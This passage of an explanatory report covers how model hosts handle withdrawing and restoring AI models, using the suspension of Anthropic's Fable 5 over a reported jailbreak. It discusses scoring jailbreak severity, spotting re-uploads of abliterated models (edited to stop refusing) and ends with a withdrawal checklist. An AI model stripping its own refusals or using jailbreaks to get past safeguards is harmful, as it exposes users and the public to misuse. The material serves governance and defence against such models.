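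It is hard to tell which change persuaded the government, so another developer in the same position would not know what to fix. Anthropic had also promised officials earlier access to new models, technical staff to help test them and faster warnings about jailbreaks. It says government testers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", so the classifier seems less likely to have been decisive. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote only that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

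A host can avoid this by stating in the withdrawal notice the conditions for bringing the model back. For Fable 5, the conditions might have been that the reported technique fails in 99% of attempts, that the filter blocks no more than a stated share of ordinary coding requests, and that an outside tester confirms both.

Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a common way to grade jailbreaks. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The proposal doesn't specify how to combine the four scores, and the choice makes a large difference. The technique in Amazon's report was probably easy to use, and it became easy to find after newspapers described it. A host that added the scores might rate the jailbreak as fairly serious, even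 though weaker models could do the same things. Multiplying them would give a result near zero, which makes more sense because a jailbreak that gives attackers no new abilities isn't dangerous, even if it is easy to use.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government instead asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Customers had to wait, but nobody lost a model they were already using.

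### Watching for copies

Anthropic never released the weights, so it had no outside copies to remove. On a repository, the uploader or a stranger can re-upload a removed model the same day, and a mirror site that stored the files before their removal may keep them. Nobody seems to have published a count of re-uploads after Hugging Face removed the advertised GLM-5.3 copy in October 2026 or the five malicious repositories that November, or checked whether sites that mirror Hugging Face kept the files.

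A host can catch exact re-uploads by comparing each new file's checksum with those of removed files. Compressed copies have different checksums, but their weights stay close to the originals, so the host also has to compare weights. If the removed model was abliterated (edited to stop it refusing requests), this comparison will also flag copies of the unaltered model, which the host can rule out by testing whether they refuse harmful requests.

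The host should also leave a page at the old address explaining what it removed and why. Developers whose programs break will find the reason there, and people who downloaded a malicious file may see it too. Repositories usually can't contact downloaders directly unless an access form recorded who they were.

### A checklist for withdrawing a model

| Before or during a withdrawal, the host should | What went wrong without it |
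|---|---|
| Save the evidence and share it with the developer in writing | Anthropic at first got only verbal evidence and had to guess which report lay behind the order |
| Repeat the finding on older models | Weaker models could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, but Anthropic's full comparison came out only after the shutdown |
| State the change it wants and a deadline | Officials and Anthropic still disagree about whether Amodei refused a fix |
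| Choose a scope it can enforce | An order about foreign nationals shut out Americans too |
| Match the scope to the harm | Gemma left AI Studio, but products built on it could still invent the same accusation |
| Warn developers whose software depends on the model | Runway's deletion broke programs that loaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 by name |
| Return an accurate error and never switch models silently | LLM Gateway marked a temporary suspension as probably permanent |
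| Check that the replacement lacks the same fault | Opus 4.8 could find the vulnerabilities that led to the suspension of Fable 5 |
| Publish its own reasons and its own part in the case | AWS's notice left out the report by Amazon's researchers |
| Offer an appeal with a different reviewer and a fixed date | Anthropic had to rely on meetings with officials, which an ordinary uploader could not get |
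| Set the conditions for return at the start | Vercel could not tell its customers if or when Fable 5 would come back |
| Search for copies and check the uploader's other models | A second abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader stayed on Hugging Face |
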